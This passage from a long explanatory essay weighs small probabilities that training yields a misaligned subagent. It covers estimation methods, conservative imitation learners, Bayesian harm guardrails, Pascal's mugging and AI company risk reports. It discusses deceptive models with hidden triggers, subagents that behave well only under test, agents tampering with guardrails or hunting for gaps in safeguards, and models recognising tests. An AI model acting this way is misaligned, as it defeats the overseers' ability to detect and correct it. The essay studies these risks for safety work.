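The other approach, activation extrapolation, can produce an estimate without finding a failure. It runs the network on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The main version splits each set of final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. A cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

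Wu and Hilton tested these methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight types of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. For each case, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Both forms of importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombines activations. The bell curve method was barely better than always guessing the same well-chosen number. The simpler form of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the form that finds combinations on the larger ones.

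These results depend partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, where their error measure is undefined. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real safety test.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark with an error measure that accepts zeros. They also introduced a new estimator:

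1. Run ordinary inputs, record the activations just before the output, and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Draw a population of activations from this distribution and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's choice.
3. Discard the activations with the lowest scores and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Move the copies by small random steps that keep them above the cut-off and reasonably typical of the fitted distribution.
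5. Repeat until the target token wins, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If half the population survives each round and the process takes 30 rounds, the estimate is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Each round only requires sampling an event that happens half the time.

The input searches that had done best in the earlier study often found no failures for the rarest tokens, so they gave estimates of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The new estimator was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Its estimates were sometimes far too low because the fitted distribution matched the real activations poorly at the extremes.

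The best method therefore depends on which errors matter most. When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, the new estimator did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, recombining activations did better. In a safety test, an estimate that is too high wastes effort, while one that is too low may lead people to use a dangerous system. But a method that overestimated the probabilities of these tokens may still underestimate the next one.

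### Hidden triggers and estimation without samples

Wu and Hilton suggested a way to apply low probability estimation to deceptive models, which is also relevant to misaligned subagents. Testers could choose an input distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour over the whole distribution. They would need a strict definition of catastrophe so that random nonsense doesn't count as one.

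The probabilities could be far smaller than those in these experiments, the smallest of which was one in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰. Each factor of RSA-2048 is about 1,024 bits long, so a random string of that length has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²³ of being one of the two factors. Importance sampling would also have to find the factors, which nobody can do.

Looking inside the network could in principle avoid this search. Wu and Hilton gave the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but anyone who knows what the function does can estimate the probability of that hash as about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Similarly, someone who understood that part of a network multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048 could estimate how often they match.

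Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took a step in this direction in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. This study also came from ARC, and Christiano was one of its senior authors. The method describes the inputs by their averages, how they vary together, and further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer of the network changes these statistics, up to the output, without running any inputs through the network.

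The researchers tested the method on simple networks with random weights. In the test of rare events, the networks had four hidden layers of 256 units each, and the event was an output passing a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with the same computation. It continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small to sample.

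The method is reliable only for random networks. Even there, its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Training adds structure to a network that its random starting weights lacked, and Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks would need information about the training process to identify this structure. A misaligned subagent would be part of that structure, so the present method doesn't cover it. If researchers could extend the method to trained networks, they could train a network to lower its estimated chance of a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never occurred in training.

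### Rare answers to ordinary questions

These studies estimate how often a random input leads to a certain output. But most language models' output is also partly random, so the same question can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

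To estimate the rate for each request with less computation, they made an unsafe version of the model. They measured the average difference between the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it while the model ran. They also blended the unsafe version with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words, so that the harmful answers would resemble ones the original might give. After choosing the settings on a sample of requests, they drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by how much less likely the original was to give it.

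The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But the probability depended heavily on wording. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million, but it was 28% when the same request was reworded.

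The method needs access to the model's internals and an automatic judge that recognises harm. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge misses. The unsafe version also has to produce the kinds of harm the original would. Researchers can easily encourage compliance with harmful requests because they have examples of it, but they have no examples for an aim they haven't discovered.

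*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of predicting behaviour in large-scale use from a small test. Its method estimates the probability of a bad answer for each of several hundred test questions, then uses only the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate to rarer questions.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For the riskiest questions, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest question in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

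Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and tried to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be from tests of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the tested requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, usually with small errors.

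The largest forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many questions as the tests, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives. Each forecast depends on ten questions, so it can change a lot with the choice of test set. Most importantly, the method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source. If a subagent behaves perfectly on everything that looks like a test, the ten highest probabilities will all be low, and the line through them will give a low forecast of the risk in real use.

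### Learners that ask when their models disagree

Another approach is to design the learner so that a bound holds from the start, without testing for every possible failure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from rewards and is pessimistic across the models it finds plausible, to keep certain risky events unlikely.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied a similar idea to a program that learns by imitating a person. The program starts with a list of models of how the person might behave, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches. Before each action, it does the following:

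1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top few. A model stays in if its weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a very small number that the engineers choose.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the person taking it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it uses what is left over as the chance of asking the person to act instead.

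Suppose two models remain. One predicts a 70% chance that the person will turn left and a 30% chance that they will turn right, while the other predicts 40% and 60%. The program turns left 40% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask for help.

If the true model of the person is among those the program keeps, the program can't choose an action itself more often than the person would. Requests for help add a little to how often the action happens. If the 70–30 model is true, the program chooses to turn right 30% of the time, and another 9% of the time it asks and the person turns right, for a total of 39%. Such increases multiply over many actions, so it matters that requests become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that they do, and that an event that is unlikely when the person acts also has a limited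 probability when the program acts.

A simulation illustrated this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The program considered about half a million models of her choices. Over 32,768 time steps, of which roughly 12,000 required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

This design offers some protection against misaligned subagents inside the models. A model might predict the person perfectly for years and then assign a high probability to a harmful action. The program will almost never take that action as long as the true model is still on the list and gives the action almost no probability. Because the models disagree, the program asks the person for help, and the person's answer reduces the bad model's weight.

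The guarantee requires the true model to be on the original list and to have enough weight for the program to keep it. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, which engineers would have to estimate. If α is too high, the program might drop the true model. If it is very low, the program has to consider more models and is likely to ask for help more often. The guarantee is also only relative to the person, so it doesn't prevent anything that the person would be likely to do.

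### A bound on harm from a Bayesian predictor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a predictor that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm might be too high. The predictor has many theories of how the world works, each with a weight that it updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the true risk. The predictor can ignore theories that have become implausible enough.

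How implausible is enough depends on a fact about Bayes' rule. If the true theory generates the data, the chance that its weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Suppose the true theory's prior weight is at least w, and people accept a probability δ that the bound fails. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every stage of learning:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory whose current weight is at least δ × w

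For example, if w is 1/1,000 and δ is 1%, the predictor must consider every theory with a current weight of at least 1 in 100,000. The table gives invented figures for one proposed action.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 in a million |
| B | Just under 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| D | 2 in a million | 1 in 2 |

Theory D falls below the cut-off, so the highest remaining prediction is C's, and the true chance of harm is at most 2% with 99% confidence. The plausibility-weighted average of all four predictions is about 5 in 100,000. The bound is about 400 times higher because the average would be far too low if C were true.

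The bound is very sensitive to the assumed prior weight of the true theory. If engineers can say only that this weight was at least one in a million, the cut-off falls to 1 in 100 million, which brings theory D back into consideration and raises the bound to 50%. More data would help if they made D less plausible. But under a simplicity prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The predictor would have to include an enormous number of strange theories until the data counted heavily against them, and it might block almost every action in the meantime. The bound doesn't apply if the true theory isn't on the list.

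The bound covers the probability that a particular action does harm, not the chance that the system proposing it contains a misaligned subagent. We don't need to estimate that chance, provided the theories correctly describe the action's effects. The predictor also needs reliable information about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might tamper with the guardrail by reaching unusual situations in which harm occurs but isn't recorded.

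Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible for a realistic set of theories, so engineers would have to approximate it, probably with a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues list imperfect probability estimates as an open problem. The network would itself come from a search, so it could contain a misaligned subagent that reports a low risk for the one action that mattered.

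## What a small chance of a misaligned subagent should change in a decision

If a search gives any weight to a candidate that contains a misaligned subagent, its chance of returning one isn't zero, as the classifier post's author accepted in the 2018 exchange with Hubinger. But this is true of a digit reader, a program that predicts people's replies, and almost everything else that a search over programs could produce, so only the size of the chance can give engineers a reason to treat them differently.

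The usual rule for decisions under risk is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o stands for each outcome in turn, P_A(o) is its probability if someone does A, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The rule is simpler when only one harm matters. If that harm has probability p and would reduce utility by L, the expected loss is p × L.

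Suppose a solution has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing harm because of a misaligned subagent, and a precaution would halve that chance. If the harm would cause a loss of L, the precaution lowers the expected loss by 0.00005 × L. It is worth taking only if its price, plus any losses from delay and new errors it introduces, is less than that amount. For a digit reader that could misdirect a batch of post at a cost of 200,000, the limit is 10, which wouldn't pay for an hour of an engineer's time. For a solution that controls equipment whose failure could cost 20 billion, the limit is a million.

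### When the argument for a small chance is wrong

The rule needs a value for p, and very small values are hard to trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

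where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Ord and colleagues supposed that a solid-looking argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the second chance is one in 100 instead, the total is about one in 100,000.

Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so a lower probability in the report would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the report gave a figure that low, the total would still be about one in a million, given the same two one-in-1,000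 chances.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in theories, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one type of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Calculation errors are more ordinary. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them.

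Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. The safety report for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, relied on an estimate of less than 2 in a billion per year for one kind of disaster. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

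That safety argument treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that high-energy collisions are safe, but people could never have observed a planet that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw after the accelerator had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody had known that until then.

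Arguments about misaligned subagents, such as the classifier post's, are much less secure than this physics. Suppose someone takes that post to imply a one-in-a-million chance for a digit reader, a figure its author never gave. If they think the argument has a 50% chance of failing, and that the chance of a misaligned subagent is one in 10,000 if it fails, their overall estimate should be about one in 20,000. Refining the one-in-a-million figure would barely change this estimate, so it would be more useful to study how likely subagents are if the argument is wrong. Similarly, a simplicity prior might penalise an agent's program by 100 bits, or a factor of about 10³⁰, but nobody should be that confident that the prior describes real training.

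Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost every alternative is higher. They also apply their correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

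A second argument helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The LHC's black-hole analysis used three arguments. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider produced would decay quickly. If they didn't decay, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

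Engineers could combine an argument about the task with a clean test record. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of misleading them and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But both might depend on the assumption that the solution behaves in use as it does in tests. If that assumption has a 1 in 200 chance of being false, the chance that both mislead them is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher than if they were independent.

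### Many searches and many copies

A chance that is small for one search may be large across many. If each of n independent searches has a chance p of returning a misaligned subagent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each search independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a misaligned subagent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 searches produces one is about 63%. A firm that retrains a system every week for ten years runs 520 searches, so its chance is about 5%.

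The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses the similar case of seatbelts. Wearing one on a single drive guards against a tiny risk, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. The post suggests that people who wear seatbelts are following a general policy against the larger risk rather than calculating the benefit for each journey. A firm that trains many systems has the same reason to set a general policy on precautions.

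If, however, one search returns a solution and the firm installs it on 10,000 machines, either every copy contains a misaligned subagent or none does.

| | 10,000 independent searches | 10,000 copies of one solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one machine has a misaligned subagent | 63% | 0.01% |
| Average number of machines with one | 1 | 1 |
| Average number, if there are any | About 1.6 | 10,000 |

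Which arrangement is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of faulty machines. If a single misaligned subagent is enough to cause the whole disaster, the independent searches are over 6,000 times as risky. If engineers can find and replace one faulty machine but couldn't cope with 10,000 failing on the same day, the copies may be worse. If the harm is proportional to the number of faulty machines, the expected loss is the same for both.

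The outcomes of real searches are usually partly correlated, because firms reuse training data, methods and tests. A cause that produces a misaligned subagent in one system may also produce one in others. Treating these searches as independent overstates the chance of at least one failure but understates the chance of many at once.

### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored. If the possible loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost any sacrifice to make a tiny chance slightly smaller.

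*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates how a tiny chance of a huge payoff can dominate an expected-value calculation. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected net gain is therefore 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

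An engineer could make the same kind of demand by claiming that a digit reader has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of containing an agent that would prevent 10⁴⁰ future lives. The expected loss would be 10 billion lives, so the rule seems to require spending the firm's whole budget on precautions. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* argues in much this way, using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

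Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed benefit, and any chance above zero, some larger benefit would be worth more even at that chance. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also applies the view to harms, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Kosonen gives an example in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. A devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹. To avoid this result, a person has to reject one of the trades, however much it offers, or deny that a series of improvements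 adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has to accept either the result or one of these two ways of avoiding it. They describe versions of the problem for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks fanaticism is the least bad option. He points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. He also argues that the alternatives make choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, extra happy lives may count for less as the total approaches that limit. A person choosing between two charities today might then need to know how many people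 lived happily in ancient Egypt.

We can resist the mugger in several ways without giving up expected value. Early in Bostrom's story, Pascal says the mugger is much less likely to pay back 20,000 livres than 100. If the chance of repayment always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never improves the deal. Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be has a similar effect, though Kosonen notes that a very high limit still allows some seemingly fanatical conclusions.

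Ord and colleagues have another reply to someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can describe how this would happen, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel out. This reply works fairly well against the engineer with the 10⁻³⁰ claim. It is weaker for a program that predicts people by simulating them, because researchers can describe how such a program might come to contain an agent and why its predictions might later change.

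*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That may be right about advanced AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle how to treat one narrow classifier, whose risk could be many orders of magnitude smaller.

### Ignoring very small chances

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, where he argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death.

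Someone then has to choose the cut-off. According to a forum *Summary* of Kosonen's working paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, and Monton thinks the choice is subjective, within reason. If correcting for a flawed argument raises the estimated chance of a misaligned subagent to 1 in 100,000, we would ignore it under Buffon's cut-off but not under Condorcet's.

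Buffon's reasoning also suits private choices better than public ones. A man of 56 may sensibly ignore his chance of dying today, but a government with 10 million citizens of that age should plan for 1,000 deaths a day.

A cut-off also gives different answers depending on how people divide the outcomes. Kosonen's example is extinction by asteroid on 4 January 2055, which is far less likely than extinction by any means this century. The same problem arises with misaligned subagents. In the earlier example of an agent that could have any of millions of aims, each version had very little weight, but together they outweighed the direct program. Dismissing each version separately would therefore mean dismissing the most likely kind of result.

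Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, is sympathetic to the approach but shows that its simple form fails. Suppose a machine picks a whole number from −1 to 10 million at random and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, since only one result loses money. But each result has a chance of less than one in 10 million, so someone who ignores such chances has no results left to base a decision on. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that supporters need a procedure for separating cases like this from cases like the mugging, and that some procedures lead back to fanatical conclusions.

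One repair is to ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability. This method adds up the probabilities of similar outcomes before comparing them with the cut-off, so dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference. Kosonen argues that even this version wouldn't let us ignore human extinction, because worse outcomes are likely enough to use up the probability we can ignore.

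Ignoring small chances also causes trouble when many small contributions add up. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and people have 10,000 cheap defences, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 1,000, no one will launch any, although launching them all would succeed more than 99% of the time. Kosonen suggests that people should consider what they can achieve together. A commenter on the summary objected that no one controls what everyone else does, so it isn't clear why a person who cares only about outcomes should use the collective figure. The objection is weaker for a firm or a regulator, which can decide for thousands of systems at once.

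Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, also argues that others can use a money pump to exploit people who ignore small probabilities. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. She thinks this makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible as an approach. However, in her essay on fanaticism, she describes a money pump against fanatics too, in a game with no upper limit on its prizes, and concludes that the debate remains unsettled.

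Engineers can make most decisions without settling this dispute. When the possible harm is limited, such as a batch of misdirected post, a tiny chance of it adds almost nothing to the expected loss. When the possible harm is enormous, the chance that a reassuring argument is flawed is often much larger than the probability of harm the argument gives. The dispute matters most when the chance of harm remains extremely small after allowing for such flaws, but the possible loss is large enough to dominate the calculation.

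### Reasoning from the worst case

Some AI safety researchers prefer to assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for doing so, because he thinks people often confuse them.

A misaligned AI system may be working against you. If it is looking for a harmful action that its reviewers will miss, it doesn't help much that most of its possible actions are harmless. Blocking nine out of ten harmful actions would prevent most accidents, but a capable agent could choose one that isn't blocked.

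Another reason is that most of the available candidates may be bad. Here the search isn't adversarial, so ordinary probabilities apply. Shlegeris reasons that if half of the policies gradient descent might find are aligned, there is a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. For rare misaligned models that could get through training, he argues that the important question is how common they are, not whether any exist. Until shortly before he wrote the post, he had mistakenly focused on whether they exist.

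This distinction suggests using different assumptions for the search and the safeguards. Suppose a search has a one-in-10,000 chance of returning a capable misaligned agent, and later safeguards stop 90% of accidental faults. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-100,000 chance of harm. But the 90% figure comes from accidental faults, whereas a misaligned agent might look for gaps in the safeguards. A cautious engineer would keep the one-in-10,000 figure for the search and assume that any such agent gets past the safeguards, which makes the chance of harm one in 10,000.

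The remaining reasons mostly concern what researchers should work on. Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every message, because a method that is secure under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers may also concentrate on cases where their work makes the most difference. In Shlegeris's example, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as alignment research progresses, so a little extra progress helps most when the chance of disaster is 50%. On a logistic curve, it helps about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. People who think disaster is unlikely therefore have a reason to work on situations worse than they expect.

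Failures that are each unlikely can also be worth dealing with when there are many of them. Shlegeris mentions a terrorist who joins the data labellers and corrupts the training data, and guesses that there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. He also passes on a suggestion that people should allow for being too optimistic about their plans in general.

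None of this makes it more likely that a particular digit reader contains an agent. Mary Phuong proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from that of when to work on cases where they do. Christiano's remark in *Open question* that "not knowing is already concerning" is about the second question. The lack of a proof is a good reason to keep looking for one, but refusing to use anything without a proof would rule out nearly everything, including digit readers.

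### Limits set in advance

Regulators in fields such as nuclear power can set a limit on risk before they assess a particular case. This makes it harder to move the limit after seeing how much it would cost to meet, but they have to say whether the limit applies to each case or to all cases together. If a limit allows each reactor one serious accident per 10,000 years, a country with 400 reactors could expect one every 25 years. Similarly, a limit of one in 10,000 for each search still allows a 63% chance of at least one misaligned subagent across 10,000 independent searches.

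Ord and colleagues show how to derive a limit for the LHC from an acceptable number of expected deaths. The Earth had about 6.5 billion people at the time, and they leave out future generations, which would make the limit stricter. They also avoid the debate about expected value by noting that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not people are averse to risk. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, then

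P(disaster) ≤ 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 in 10 million

Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument. The 1,000 deaths are only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the LHC's supporters would have to defend a low chance of disaster given a flaw.

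Safety cases offer a less numerical way to make such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them, and researchers now debate how to write them for advanced AI. Someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. For misaligned subagents, a numerical limit would also be hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk to compare with it.

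### How AI companies state the risk

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assessed the models the AI company had deployed as of that summer. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by these models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had earlier argued for tool AI, co-wrote it, and Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy.

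Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion in a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, calling the overall risk "very low but not negligible". That report covers harm that comes largely from the model's own actions and excludes deliberate misuse by people. The factors that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers when assessing sabotage include experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model even on purpose, and tests before release.

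METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with the overall rating. Its main disagreement was about the tests for misalignment. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. Ord and colleagues recommend taking this kind of doubt about an argument into account. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence against frequent failures, but like the 3/n limit, they reveal little about whether the model would behave differently in new circumstances.

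Anthropic's second Risk Report covers February to July 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The post says Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and worsened its earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. The earlier rating had looked sound for months because nobody knew about the gap.

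These ratings concern the whole path from a misaligned model to a catastrophe, so they are not estimates of how often training produces a misaligned subagent. A model could contain one and still receive a low rating because the model is too weak to do much damage. The ratings also don't work as limits, like a maximum accident rate for a reactor, because both the pilot report and METR's review assessed models that people were already using.

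OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out which models the company assesses for catastrophic risks under a California law and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. It covers released models and, for risks from circumventing oversight, some that OpenAI uses only internally. Deciding which models to assess is separate from deciding how much risk to accept.

Anthropic expressed its overall ratings in words, which makes them hard to use in an expected-loss calculation. If "very low" meant one in 100,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, a precaution that halves the risk would have become 100 times as valuable when the rating changed from "very low" to "low". If they meant one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, it would have become only twice as valuable. Readers can tell from the new rating that the company now considers the risk higher, but not which additional precautions have become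 worth taking.
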